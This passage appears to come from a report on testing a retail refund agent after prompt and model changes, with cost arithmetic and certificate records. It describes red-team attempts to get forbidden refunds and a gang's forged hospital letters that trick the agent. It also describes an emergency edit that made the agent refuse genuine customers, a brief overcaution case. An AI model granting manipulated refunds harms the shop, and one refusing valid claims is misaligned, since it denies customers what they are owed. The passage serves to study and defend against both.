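| Full internal test | Staff make 1,000 attempts to get forbidden refunds, including new methods | 5 days, $10,000 | A new model or tool, a higher refund limit, a failed quick repeat or an incident |
| Outside test | Outsiders choose their own attacks | 15 days, $60,000 | A new generation of model, an incident that revealed a method the staff had missed, or a year since the last one |

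In most months, the new prompt passes the quick retest and goes live the same day. The saved requests include many from honest customers, so an agent that refused everyone would fail.

In March, the new prompt has a line telling the agent to be more generous to loyal customers. Forbidden refunds rise from 23 to 48 in the 2,300 saved requests, an increase that is hard to explain by chance. The staff rewrite the line, and the corrected prompt gets a full internal test before it goes live.

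The supplier describes its April update as a minor change that speeds up answers. The shop still runs a full internal test because it cannot tell which behaviours the new weights changed. The agent passes, and the shop sees no need to bring in outside testers.

In July, a gang uses forged hospital letters to get 40 refunds. That night, the staff tell the agent to reject any claim that mentions a hospital. They don't test the edit first, because the gang would keep collecting money during the test. The next morning, the quick repeat shows that the agent is now turning away customers with genuine letters, so the staff tell it to pass these claims to a person instead.

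The shop then runs a full internal test. Its staff had practised with forged courier letters but had never thought of forging hospital documents, so the shop also pays outsiders $20,000 for a shorter test of forged documents alone. It lowers the agent's refund limit from $100 to $20 until the outsiders finish.

In September, a new generation of the model comes out that can also search the web. The shop keeps the old model running while its staff and the outside testers examine the new one. This test also counts as the yearly outside test, and the shop uses the approved version as the baseline for later quick repeat tests.

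By December, the shop has made 17 changes: twelve monthly edits, the correction in March, two edits in July and two new models. It has run 17 quick repeats, four full internal tests, and one short and one full outside test, at a total cost of $128,500. Sending every change to outsiders for a full test would have cost just over $1 million and taken 255 working days, about as many as there are in a year. Testing only when the weights changed would have cost less than the shop's plan, but the only tests would have been in April and September, and they would have missed March's faulty prompt.

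Under this plan, each quick repeat has about a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly suggesting that the agent got worse, which would trigger an unnecessary full test. Over 17 repeats, the shop has about a one in three chance of running at least one such test.

### Cost, delay and stale certificates

The shop could also run full internal tests at regular intervals, in case something goes wrong that none of its triggers catch. A simple calculation shows how often that would be worthwhile. If it runs N tests a year at even intervals, a fault that appears at a random time lasts 6/N months on average before the next test. With C as the cost of a test, f as the number of such faults a year and L as the loss per month from each, the yearly cost is:

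Cost = N × C + f × L × 6/N

Suppose a test costs $10,000, a fault appears every two years, and each fault costs $30,000 a month until somebody finds it. Testing once a year then costs a total of $100,000 a year, mostly from undetected faults. Testing twelve times a year costs $127,500, nearly all of it for the tests. Testing three times a year is cheapest, at $60,000.

The best number of tests rises with the square root of the loss, so if each fault did four times as much damage, the shop should test twice as often. The formula assumes that every test finds the fault, which is optimistic. It is also a poor guide for rare disasters, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can reliably estimate f or L for them, and finding the fault a few months later could be too late. For such dangers, testing before each relevant change matters more than the interval between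 tests.

Delay can also be harmful, especially when the change is a repair. When GPT-4o became too flattering, for example, OpenAI first edited the system prompt. If a rule had required a full test before any material change, users would have had the faulty version for longer. A sensible rule would let a company make an emergency change before testing it if the change only restricts what the system can do, and require the test the next day. The test is still necessary because even a change like this can cause problems, as the shop's hospital edit shows.

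Testing too rarely can also mislead a company's customers. A buyer who sees a certificate may skip tests it would otherwise have run, and may not know that the company has since replaced the model. AIUC suggests keeping a record of the configuration assessed, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, and whether the system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If the shop gave its insurer such a record in December, the insurer could see that outsiders tested the current model in September, and that the three prompt edits since then had passed only the quick repeat.
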